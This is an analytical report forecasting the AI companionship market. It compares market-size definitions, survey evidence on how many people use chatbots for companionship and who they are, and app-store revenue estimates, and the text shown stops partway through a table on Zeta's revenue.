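# Forecasting the AI Companionship Market, 2026 to 2036

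## What counts as an AI companion, and how the market is measured

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship, or for character roleplay. Some people use a dedicated companion app, a product built and sold for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai or Zeta. Others use a general assistant, a multi-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Companionship use means turning to any AI system for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, whatever its maker intended.

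Estimates of what the AI companionship market was worth in 2025 differ by a factor of about 300. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each one counts.

### What a companion product does

Most companion apps run on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system that also powers ChatGPT. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes how developers add a definition of the character's persona, a memory store that carries details from one conversation to the next, and humanlike cues. Documents from a Texas court case list Character.AI's cues as typing indicators, "um" and "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and voices with tone and inflection. These cues make users more likely to mistake the output for a person's, but they do not improve the answers.

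In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) describe how Replika users name their character, design its avatar, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it by voice call or in augmented reality. Many other products also generate pictures and video of the character.

With a general assistant, the user usually wants the task done and the conversation over. A companion product succeeds when the user comes back to talk. That is a difference in design, though, and people's habits don't follow it closely. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, treats companionship as a relation between a person and a machine: a coordinated connection that the person values for its own sake, that unfolds over time and that feels good. By this test ChatGPT can be a companion, and a Replika account that someone opened once is not. Manoli and colleagues surveyed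 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some had made Replika a writing assistant and others had made ChatGPT an emotional confidant. The study recruited only heavy users, so it establishes that the uses overlap and leaves open how often. (California and New York have each written a definition of companion chatbots into law, with different tests; these belong with the other legal questions.)

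### From XiaoIce to general assistants

People confided in chatbots long before chatbots were good at conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. How readily users opened up to it alarmed him. Later, toys and robots such as the Tamagotchi virtual pet and Sony's robot dog AIBO met some of the same needs.

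AI companionship became a mass product in China, where Microsoft launched XiaoIce in May 2014 on messaging services such as WeChat and QQ. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an early account of the field, distinguishes such "social chatbots" from older ones by their purpose, which was to serve users' needs for communication, affection and belonging rather than to pass for human in a test. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how its engineers designed it to form long-term emotional connections with users. For the Chinese market, they analysed the conversations of millions of people and then wrote the persona of an affectionate, funny 18-year-old girl. They tuned the system to maximise the expected number of conversational turns per session, and the average reached 23.

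Replika followed in 2017. Its developer, Luka, built it after the company's founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Manoli and colleagues report that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, with a surge during Covid-19 social distancing.

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public the next year. Users create the characters, and by 2026 they had made more than 18 million. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid roughly $2.7 billion for a licence and hired the founders back. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* reported that 20 million people used the app each month and that it had hundreds of newer rivals. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, to sell itself under court supervision. In *An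 Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company conceded in court filings that its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

Meanwhile, companionship use had spread to products that nobody had marketed for it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for a time and began making its successor "warmer and friendlier". Some makers of general assistants have deliberately pursued this use. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa et al., 2025) notes that xAI added companion characters to its Grok app in July 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study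 of ChatGPT conversations, found that participants treated the system as a companion in 14.2% of conversational turns, as an advisor in 47.6% and as an assistant in 38.1%. The companion share grew notably over time, and speaking aloud seemed to encourage it.

### Three boundaries of "the market"

The narrowest definition counts only dedicated companion apps. Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and revenue, used this definition for figures reported in BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). It found 337 apps that were active and earning money in mid-2025, excluding ChatGPT and Grok, and expected them to take in more than $120 million that year. The main advantage of this definition is that analysts can list the apps and track them from month to month, but it leaves out people who confide in ChatGPT.

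The middle boundary includes all companionship use, so any estimate depends on how much of general assistants' revenue is attributed to companionship. Qian and colleagues scanned 110 platforms, seven of them general assistants, and multiplied the assistants' revenue by an assumed companionship share of either 3.4% or 39.8%. The lower share gives $164 million a year for the assistants alone, and the higher share gives $1.8 billion. Adding the other platforms implies a total market of roughly $1.2 billion or $2.9 billion.

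Neither share is well supported. The lower one comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), an analysis of about 4.5 million conversations. Anthropic classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need drove them, and under 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Qian and colleagues added the two figures, although the first already includes the second. Most of the affective conversations were requests for advice or coaching. The same calculation using only companionship and roleplay gives less than $25 million. The upper share comes from a month-long OpenAI trial whose participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The appendix to the market scan also gives 39.8% both as the share of small talk and as the sum of small talk, emotional support and roleplay. The range is therefore better read as showing how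 much the estimate depends on the assumed share than as a pair of limits.

The widest definitions add voice assistants, toys, robots and workplace tools. Grand View Research's *AI Companion Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* (2026) values the market at $36.79 billion in 2025. Its segments include businesses, healthcare and education, and it profiles IBM, Zoom and the data-analysis firm KNIME alongside Character.AI and Luka. An earlier edition cites two products that few people would call friends, IBM's customer-service bot and Zoom's "AI Companion", which summarises office chats and picks out action items.

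| Boundary | What it includes | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion apps | 337 mobile apps, without ChatGPT or Grok | Over $120 million (BusinessGhana, from Appfigures) |
| All companionship use | Dedicated products plus an assumed share of general assistants | About $1.2 to $2.9 billion (implied by Qian and colleagues) |
| Widest definitions | Also business, healthcare and education tools | $36.79 billion (Grand View Research) |

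Differing market definitions explain only part of the variation in the table. Without general assistants, the middle row still totals about $1.1 billion, roughly nine times the Appfigures figure. Qian and colleagues covered websites as well as apps, included part of Snapchat's revenue for its built-in chatbot, and assigned a nominal $145,000 to each company that disclosed no figures. A broader label doesn't always mean a larger estimate either. GII Research puts the "AI companion platform market" at $598 million in 2025, while Fortune Business Insights gives $12.14 billion for voice-based companion products alone, a category it links to smart devices and connected cars.

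### What each measure counts and misses

Prevalence is the share of a population that reports a given use over a stated period, and it depends heavily on the question asked. In one sample of chatbot users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Of the rest, 46.8% described the relationship in companionship terms. Among participants who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one companionship-oriented conversation. Counting messages instead of people gives lower figures. A person who confides in ChatGPT one night a month counts fully in a share of users but adds very little to a share of messages. United Nations University summarises an analysis of ChatGPT in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games or role-play.

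Download counts are easy to obtain but are weak evidence of use, because they include apps deleted the same evening, count one person several times if they install several apps, and leave out people who chat in a browser. Registered-user totals also include people who have left. XiaoIce's figure of 660 million counts sign-ups rather than people still talking to the bot, since Zhou and colleagues describe it as "active users (i.e., subscribed users)". According to Rijo, the operator has never had the number audited. Replika's 30 million may well be a similar total.

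Monthly active users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a month, is a better measure because it excludes people who have stopped using the product. But it still counts someone who visits once the same as someone who visits every day. Qian and colleagues counted about 29 million monthly visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites and 13 million to sites that mix several kinds of companionship. Visitors to the first group came 3 times a month and visitors to the second came 16 times, so the category with fewer people had about twice the traffic. Adding up the users of several apps also double-counts anyone who uses two of them. Retention, the share of users still active after a given time, would help distinguish a fad from lasting use, but Qian and colleagues list it among the data they lacked.

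Time spent comes closest to measuring attachment. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day. Qian and colleagues report 3.5 minutes per session across companion platforms. The two figures are compatible because the first is a day's total on a popular app and the second is an average over single website visits. XiaoIce's engineers knew that such measures can be gamed. A bland reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can add turns to today's conversation while driving the user away for good, so they averaged conversation length over one to six months. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that time spent brings in no money by itself, while every message adds to inference cost, the computing cost of producing a model's replies.

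Consumer spending is what users pay through the app stores before the stores take their fee, and net revenue is what the developer keeps. With a 30% fee, $100 of consumer spending becomes $70 of net revenue. Writers often confuse the two. Rijo describes Appfigures' companion-app totals as consumer spending, but Ariel (2025), in the Appfigures note *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)*, explains that the firm's revenue estimates there are net unless otherwise specified. Both measures exclude advertising income and payments made outside the stores. Ariel's figure for Gemini, for instance, covers only Apple's store because the app doesn't use in-app purchases on Google Play.

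An annualised run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.ai's advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months. The last month gives a run rate of $30 million. If the rise was steady, revenue averaged about $1.5 million a month over that period, or $18 million a year. For a growing company, the run rate overstates the past year's revenue, and using it as a forecast assumes that monthly revenue will stay at its latest level.

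### The revenue identity

A forecast of yearly revenue, however elaborate, comes down to a few quantities:

**revenue = population × prevalence × share who pay × yearly payment per payer + users × advertising revenue per user**

"Users" here means population times prevalence. For a single product, its active users take the place of both.

Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users. According to 杨, about 139,000 of them paid, or under 0.7%. At the list price of $9.99 a month, they would bring in about $17 million a year. Advertising at the latest monthly rate would add $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user. The total is $47 million, but 杨 puts the company's total annualised revenue at about $30 million. Store fees and discounts could explain part of the gap, and the inputs probably date from different months, a common source of error in such calculations.

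Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who is 50% too high on each of the four terms before the plus sign overestimates subscriptions by a factor of about five. General assistants are also hard to classify. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to write code and also talks to it about loneliness could count as a full companionship payer, a fraction of one, or none. The identity leaves out licensing fees, hardware sales and contracts with businesses, so it suits the first two boundaries but not the widest.

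Population and prevalence come from the section on how many people use AI for companionship. The share of users who pay and the yearly payment per payer come from the section on what users spend, and advertising revenue per user comes from the section on costs and profit. Competition determines how users divide between dedicated apps and general assistants, and age limits can remove whole groups from the population. The scenarios then set 2036 values for each term.

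## How many people use AI for companionship, and who they are

About 4% of American adults say they use chatbots for companionship, and about 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Roughly 15% have used AI for companionship at least once. Looser questions produce higher figures, up to 33% of adults in one British sample. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 4% is about 11 million people and 33% would be about 89 million. The choice of question can therefore change a revenue forecast eightfold, even with the same price assumptions.

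### The main surveys

In July 2025 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,437 American adults about eight uses of AI. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 60% had used AI to search for information and 16% had used it for companionship, the least common of the eight uses. Among people under 30, about a quarter had used it for companionship, according to the AP's story, which Florida Politics carried. An expert forecast later used the poll's figure for daily use, 6%, as its baseline.

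*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a larger survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot, and 49% said yes. On separate items, 8% of those users said they ever use chatbots "for companionship" and 20% said they ever use them "for emotional support or advice", which is 4% and 10% of all adults.

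Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center cast a much wider net. Its report is called *The Rise of AI Companions*, like the 2025 study of users' chat histories, but the two are separate works. In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked American adults who use the internet whether they had used a language model for any of seven purposes in the past six months:

- amusing or entertaining themselves
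- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters
- companionship when lonely
- discussing their feelings
- roleplaying scenarios they might face
- romantic chat

Elon counted anyone who picked at least one as an "AI companion user", and 27% did.

YouGov also asked Americans about companionship in two of its own polls, a year apart and in nearly the same words. The share who had ever used AI to "engage in conversation for companionship" was 16% in *AI Uses* (2025) and 14% in *AI Usage* (2026).

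The highest figure for adults comes from a British survey in which a third of respondents had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the census, before an experiment that varied how warmly an AI behaved towards them. In another British poll, of 2,189 people aged 16 to 75, nearly one in five turned to AI for personal advice (Ipsos, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*).

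The evidence is thinner for the rest of the world. The research firm Kantar surveyed adults in ten countries, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa. More than one in five use AI tools for companionship, according to EMARKETER's *Over 1 in 5 Adults Use AI Tools for Companionship* (2025). Kantar interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, so Singapore had about as many respondents as India. It conducted the interviews online, so its samples in poorer countries probably over-represent people who already use AI.

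| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July 2025 | 1,437 US adults, randomly recruited panel | Ever using AI for companionship | 16%; about 25% of under-30s |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults, randomly recruited panel | Do you ever use chatbots "for companionship"? | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Same | Do you ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice"? | 10% |
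| YouGov | April 2025 | 1,099 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | Have you ever used AI to "engage in conversation for companionship"? | 16% |
| YouGov | April 2026 | 697 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | Same | 14% |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon) | May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users, online panel | Any of seven social or emotional purposes, past six months | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,028 UK adults entering an AI experiment | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33%; 8% weekly; 4% daily |
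| Ipsos | July 2025 | 2,189 people aged 16 to 75 in Great Britain, online | Turning to AI for personal advice | Nearly 20% |
| EMARKETER, from Kantar | April to May 2025 | 10,007 adults in ten countries, online | Using AI tools for companionship | Over 20% |

Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companionship use as high as 70% among American teens, compared with a quarter of adults under 30. Age alone probably can't explain such a large gap between groups only a few years apart. A broad definition of a companion, combined with a question about any past use, would explain it more easily. Teenagers do seem to be the heaviest users, but the 70% figure is a poor guide to how many of them have an ongoing relationship with an AI.

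### Why the answers run from 4% to 33%

Pew's and Elon's headline figures differ by a factor of nearly seven, mostly because the surveys count different purposes. They agree closely on the activities both cover. Elon's companion users make up 27% of adult internet users. Of these companion users, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 38% had asked it for personal advice, or about 5% and 10% of adult internet users. Pew's figures are 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon's results also imply that about 9% of adult internet users discuss feelings with AI, 5% use it for roleplay and 2% for romantic chat.

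Counting entertainment raises the Elon total. Two-thirds of the companion users picked it, more than any of the other six purposes, and someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick just once would qualify. Without it, the total would be between 10% and 27% of internet users. The lower limit counts only the 38% of companion users who asked for personal advice, and the upper limit assumes that everyone who wanted entertainment also had another purpose. The Elon survey also asked people to describe their relationship with AI. For 45% it was just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, while 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. That 17% also amounts to about 5% of internet users.

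However, a forecaster can't exclude all entertainment use, because character roleplay is part of this market. Many people who spend their evenings on Character.AI would call it fun rather than companionship, and Pew's 4% figure is too narrow to include them.

Tense probably explains part of the gap between Pew's 4% and AP-NORC's 16%. YouGov's "Have you ever used" counts someone who tried it once two years ago, whereas Pew's "Do you ever use" suggests a current habit. AP-NORC, which reports the share "ever using" AI for each task, got a result close to YouGov's. The list of purposes can't explain the gap between Pew and AP-NORC, because both asked about companionship by name. Sampling error can't explain it either, because both recruit their panels at random and their margins of error are at most 1.6 and 3.6 percentage points, respectively.

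Another part of the difference comes from the filter question. Pew asked about companionship only if people had said they use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", which removed 51% of adults. In YouGov's 2026 poll, only 31% said they never use AI tools. Someone who chats to a smart speaker or a game character might well say they use AI but not a chatbot.

If tense explains most of the gap, only about a quarter of the people who have tried AI companionship still use it. This is only a hint about retention, because the two polls were worded differently. The British data are consistent with it. One in three had used AI for company or support within the year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the 33% are therefore occasional users, whom a subscription business can't count on.

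The British figure may also be inflated by how the sample was recruited. Every participant had agreed to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and people who dislike chatbots would mostly have declined. Kirk and colleagues matched participants to the census on characteristics such as age and sex, but census matching doesn't correct for this.

Opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, can overstate behaviour through careless answers, especially when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of respondents click "yes" to everything to finish faster, a true rate of 30% appears as 31%, but a true rate of 1% appears as 3%. In YouGov's opt-in panel, 1% of Americans said they already have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and another 1% said they have a deep emotional bond with one. The real shares could be well below that. Randomly recruited panels are less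 prone to such errors but still have problems. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who declined at any stage since recruitment, is 3%.

In the revenue identity, prevalence and the share who pay should use the same definition of AI companionship. Multiplying Elon's 27% by the paying share among Replika's users would assume that people who use Gemini for entertainment are as willing to subscribe as people who have named their companion and designed its face.

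### Surveys and conversation logs

These survey figures sit oddly beside the conversation logs already described, with 1.9% of ChatGPT messages on relationships and personal reflection and under 0.5% of Claude conversations on companionship or roleplay. Sceptics can take the logs as proof that the surveys exaggerate. The arithmetic doesn't support them:

**share of messages = share of users who do it × share of their messages spent on it × their message volume relative to the average user**

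Pew found that 20% of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. This is compatible with such messages making up only 1.9% of the total, because if these users send as many messages as everyone else, only about one in ten of their messages needs to be for support or advice. Similarly, the 8% of users who seek companionship would produce 0.5% of all conversations if one in sixteen of theirs were for companionship. The required shares are smaller if these people use chatbots more than average, as the surveys suggest.

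This shows that the two kinds of evidence are compatible, but it doesn't confirm either of them. The logs cover users worldwide, while the Pew figures cover only Americans, and Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. The categories also don't match exactly. A classifier uses only the text, so a widower who asks for a soup recipe because he is lonely is counted under cooking. Classification rules affect these estimates a great deal, and may partly explain why the companion share in *Bowling with ChatGPT* was several times that in the company logs.

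Neither log includes dedicated companion apps, where nearly every message is companionship or roleplay by design. Character.AI users average 75 minutes a day, so a small number of people can generate a very large number of messages. Companionship could therefore make up a much larger share of all chatbot messages than it does of ChatGPT messages.

The survey figures belong in the revenue identity, and the message figures belong in the estimate of inference cost. The message figures also help estimate how much companionship is worth to a company that sells a general assistant. If a user who sends one message in ten about personal matters pays at all, they are probably paying for what they do in the other nine.

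### General assistants and dedicated apps

Most companionship use happens in general assistants. The most direct evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI specifically designed for companionship. Only a third of the sample had sought companionship, so these must be shares of that third. General assistants therefore lead by about 14 to 1 in Britain, and around 2% of all the adults surveyed had used a purpose-built companion.

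American figures also show general-purpose chatbots ahead of dedicated companion apps. Among companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Gemini and 8% Character.AI. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini, 1% Character.AI and another 1% something not on the list. The most-used figures somewhat overstate the lead in companionship because the question covered use for any purpose. A person who works with Copilot all day and talks to a Character.AI boyfriend for an hour at night counts as a Copilot user.

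Dedicated apps look bigger in Pew's data. Three percent of American adults use Character.ai, far fewer than use ChatGPT (44%) or Gemini (24%), but close to the 4% who use any chatbot for companionship. If every Character.ai user also used chatbots for companionship, they would make up about three-quarters of all companionship users. The real overlap must be much lower, since many people use Character.ai for stories and games. Still, the more narrowly companionship is defined, the larger the share of users on dedicated apps. These apps serve a tiny share of people who want advice on a bad week, but probably a considerable share of those who want a character to talk to.

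Pew's 3% corresponds to about 8 million American adults, which is plausible for a service that reported over 20 million monthly users worldwide. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Pew's includes people who open the app only twice a year and the company's includes teenagers.

### Who the users are

Age makes the clearest difference. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 24% of adults under 30 had used AI for companionship, compared with 20% of those aged 30 to 44, 11% of those aged 45 to 64, and 3% of those 65 and over. Pew found that 20% of under-30s use chatbots for emotional support or advice, about twice the share among people aged 30 to 49, and that the share falls again after 50. In Britain, the odds of having sought companionship from AI fell by about 2% with each additional year of age, so a 60-year-old had roughly half the odds of a 25-year-old.

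Some of this age gap reflects who uses chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 use them, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, a ratio of about three to one. Elon's broad measure shows a similar ratio, 36% to 14%. When YouGov asked specifically about companionship, the ratio was eight to one, although only 143 people over 65 answered the question, so the exact figure is unreliable. Older people who use chatbots seem willing to use them for entertainment but reluctant to use them for companionship.

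People in their thirties and early forties use AI for companionship almost as much as the youngest adults, and perhaps just as much. Elon found 38% among those aged 30 to 49, slightly more than among under-30s. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 32% of people aged 30 to 44 used AI for companionship, compared with 27% of the youngest group. A year later the figure for ages 30 to 44 was 20%, a drop about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce in groups of 175 and 159 people. A product aimed only at students would miss a large part of the adult market that has more money than students do.

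Men and women differ more in what they use AI companionship for than in whether they use it. Pew found no gender difference in using AI for companionship, though women were slightly more likely to use it for emotional support. Elon's broad measure was higher for men than women (30% to 24%), largely because more men picked entertainment. Among Elon's companion users, men were more likely to have used AI for romantic chat (11% to 6%) and roleplay (21% to 12%), while women were more likely to have asked for personal advice (42% to 35%) and discussed feelings (37% to 28%). With about 500 people of each sex, gaps of this size are believable, but the estimates of their size are imprecise.

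Income has no stable relationship with companionship use. In 2025, YouGov found the highest rate, 23%, in families earning over $100,000 and the lowest, 11%, in the middle income band. In 2026, the middle band had the highest rate, at 20%. Better-off people are more likely to use chatbots at all (66% of upper-income adults in Pew's survey, against 41% of lower-income adults), but poorer users seem more likely to use them for company. Among companion users in Elon's survey, 24% of those earning under $50,000 had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of those earning $100,000 or more. If that pattern is real, the people with the strongest need are the least able to pay for a subscription.

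The surveys also differ on education. In YouGov's 2026 poll, college graduates reported higher use than non-graduates (18% to 11%). In Elon's survey, use was lowest among people with no more than a high school education (24%) and those with postgraduate degrees (25%), and about 30% among those in between. Black and Hispanic adults in the Elon survey reported somewhat higher use (31% and 32%) than white adults (26%).

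How much a person uses AI in general predicts companion use better than most of these traits. Two-thirds of daily AI users in the Elon survey qualified as companion users, compared with 30% of people who use AI a few times a year. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times more likely to have sought companionship or support. Causation may run in either direction, because frequent use may lead to personal conversation, and confiding in a chatbot every evening makes someone a daily user.

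Isolation helps predict which companion users turn to AI for comfort, but not which use it for romantic chat. Elon sorted its companion users by how sociable they are, using questions about seeing people and making plans. Among the least sociable, 29% had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. Romantic chat hardly varied, at 10% and 9%, and the sociable were more likely to use AI for entertainment and slightly more likely to use it for roleplay. A forecast that sizes the whole market by counting lonely people would therefore leave out many customers and include many people who have no interest.

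### Whether companionship use is growing

The best test of whether use is growing is to repeat the same question, as YouGov has done in the United States. The share of respondents who said they had ever used AI for companionship was 16% in April 2025 and 14% in April 2026. A real fall is unlikely, because people who have used it once still count as having used it. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, so the share could have risen by up to about 2 points. That is less growth than many market forecasts assume, at least in the number of people who have tried it.

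The flat figure stands out because people used AI more overall during the same year. The share of adults using AI tools at least daily rose from 13% to 21%. Use for looking up answers rose from 51% to 60%, for health advice from 24% to 30%, and for advice on a personal matter from 22% to 25%. Comparing the task figures calls for some caution because YouGov showed everyone all 20 tasks in 2025 but showed each person a random 15 out of 23 in 2026.

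Answers to questions about attachment have barely changed either. In October, 61% of the 5,484 respondents to YouGov's *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025) answered "definitely not" and 1% said they already had such a bond. Six months later the figures were 59% and 1%. For YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), the corresponding figures went from 81% and 1% to 78% and 1%. Six months is a short time for attitudes to change, but the larger October sample makes these results better evidence of stability than the companionship question alone.

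None of this rules out growth in use by people who have already started. A question about whether someone has *ever* used AI for companionship can't detect when someone goes from one conversation a month to one every night, and that growth would matter most for revenue. Repeated measurements of weekly or daily use would show whether it is happening, but the 6% from AP-NORC and the 4% from Britain have each been measured only once so far.

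New chatbot users won't add much to the number of people using AI for companionship in the near term. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 5% of these non-users said they were highly likely to start within a year, and 16% said somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups started, about 11% of adults would join the 49% who already use chatbots. If 8% of these new users sought companionship, the same share as among existing users, the share of adults using chatbots for companionship would rise from 4% to just under 5%.

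In 2026, 14% of Americans told YouGov that they had not used AI for companionship but would consider it. If all of them tried it, the share who have ever done so would double to 28%. A larger rise would require others to change their minds, and 69% said they would not consider it, up from 59% the year before. Some of that increase came from people who had previously been unsure, and the change in the questionnaire may have contributed, but the increase is larger than sampling error alone would produce.

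Over ten years, the number of people who use AI for companionship could depend more on generational change than on persuading new users. People now aged 30 to 44 use it about twice as often as people aged 45 to 64, and by 2036 most of them will have moved into the older group. If they keep the habit, prevalence will rise even if nobody else takes it up. If the habit depends on a stage of life, such as living alone or having free evenings, they will stop as they age and the total will hardly change. Surveys taken a year apart aren't enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

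## What users spend on companion apps

Users are on course to spend about $900 million on dedicated companion apps through Apple's and Google's stores in 2026. Web payments and advertising probably bring the total to around $1.3 billion, though anything from $0.9 billion to $2 billion fits the evidence. Few companion companies publish accounts, so these figures rest mainly on outside estimates of app revenue by Appfigures and Sensor Tower.

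### How the trackers estimate spending

Apple and Google publish charts of the highest-earning apps, but not what each app earns. Some developers share their sales with tracking firms, which can use that data to estimate what an app at a given chart position earns, and so estimate the sales of apps that don't share theirs. The firms keep their exact models secret. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, an article about Sensor Tower's annual report, describes the inputs only as proprietary data and data from developers.

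Like all store data, Sensor Tower's figures omit advertising and web payments. They also leave out every app store except Apple's and Google's, according to the same article. In China most people download apps from stores run by domestic companies, so the figures omit nearly all spending on Android phones there. They also exclude adult sites that have no app, and other methods don't fill that gap. Qian and colleagues found revenue data for a fifth of the companies with mixed-use products but only 4.2% of those selling romantic and sexual companions.

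Small apps' revenue is hard to estimate but has little effect on the total. According to BusinessGhana, the top 10% of companion apps earn 89% of the category's revenue. If that split held in the first half of 2025, about 34 apps averaged $2.1 million each and the other 300 or so averaged $30,000. A tracker's total therefore depends more on whether its list includes a given hit app than on whether the list has 200 apps or 500.

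### What the two trackers found

| Tracker | Period | Apps covered | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | First half of 2025 | 337 companion apps | $82 million |
| Appfigures | First half of 2026 | 214 romantic and adult apps | $162.8 million |
| Sensor Tower | First quarter of 2026 | "AI social companion" apps | $150 million |
| Sensor Tower | January 2026 | Companion apps | 316 million yuan, about $45 million |
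| Sensor Tower | August 2026 | Companion apps | 656 million yuan, about $94 million |

Appfigures' two totals cover different apps, so the 99% increase from the first to the second, a year later, doesn't measure the category's growth. The first list included any app where users talk to a synthetic character with a personality, including friends and fantasy figures, as Appetizer Mobile explains. The second has only romantic and adult apps. If all of those would have qualified for the first list, the whole category grew by more than 99%. If some are adult products that the earlier definition left out, it may have grown by less. The first list also covered only apps still on sale in mid-2025, so it would have missed an app that earned money that spring and then disappeared. Measuring growth would require following one list of apps through both periods. The closest figure Appfigures has published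 is a 64% rise in revenue in 2025 over the same part of 2024.

The 2025 figures are also hard to reconcile. Appfigures reported $82 million for the first six months and expected "over $120 million" for the year, which would mean that revenue roughly halved in the second half of a year of rapid growth. The first number may be before store fees and the second after them, since doubling $82 million gives $164 million, and subtracting 30% leaves $115 million. Either way, $164 million is a better guess than $120 million for what users spent in 2025 on the apps in that list.

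Sensor Tower's series is more useful for measuring growth. *외로움 달래는 AI에 지갑 열었다…'감성 AI' 돌풍* (이, 2026) reports that in-app revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times that of the first quarter of 2023, so it more than doubled each year on average. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reports growth of about 30% over the previous quarter, the fastest of any kind of generative AI app. The monthly figures are consistent with the quarterly figure of $150 million, since January's spending was $45 million at about 7 yuan to the dollar, close to a third of the total.

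Users spent $94 million in August, an annualised run rate of $1.1 billion. The calendar-year total will be lower because they spent much less in the early months. If monthly spending rose steadily from January to August, users spent about $365 million in the first half and $550 million in the first eight months. Four more months at August's level would bring the year's total to about $920 million.

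Appfigures' estimate of $162.8 million for the first half is less than half of Sensor Tower's implied $365 million. App store fees may explain some of the gap, since Appfigures usually reports what developers keep. Adding back a 30% fee raises its estimate to $233 million. The remaining gap of about $130 million could be spending on friendship and general roleplay apps, which Appfigures' 2026 list excludes, or it could come from differences between the two firms' estimation models.

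Trackers' revenue estimates can differ by up to a factor of two even for a single app, where there is no question about which apps to count. Sensor Tower expected AI apps to take in more than $4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026 Report*, and 9to5Mac puts ChatGPT's share of generative AI revenue at roughly 60% in the second quarter. These figures imply about $400 million a month for ChatGPT. The tracking firm AppMagic put it at "over $200 million" for July, as 财讯网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026) reports.

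### What store data miss

Zeta, a character-chat app run by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, is one of the few companion apps for which store estimates can be compared with the company's own revenue. It ranked third in the world by companion revenue in early 2026. Store estimates put spending in Zeta at about $33 million for the first half of the year. Scatter Lab's revenue for the same six months was 70.9 billion won, or $47 million at the exchange rate in 이's report.

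Some of that revenue may not come from Zeta. Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company had quarterly sales of about 5.2 billion won and credited Zeta for its rapid growth. Even if, implausibly, none of those sales came from Zeta and the other business has stayed the same size, that business would bring in 10.4 billion won every six months, leaving Zeta with 60.5 billion, or 85% of the 2026 figure. Zeta's share is therefore probably between 85% and 100%, unless Scatter Lab has built another large business since.

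It is also unclear whether the company records its revenue before or after the app stores take their fee. If it does so after, only $23 million of the $33 million counts as revenue, and a larger share of its revenue must have come from outside the stores.

| Assumption | Zeta's revenue | Earned outside the stores | Total paid per $1 of store spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fees, 85% Zeta | $40 million | $7 million | $1.21 |
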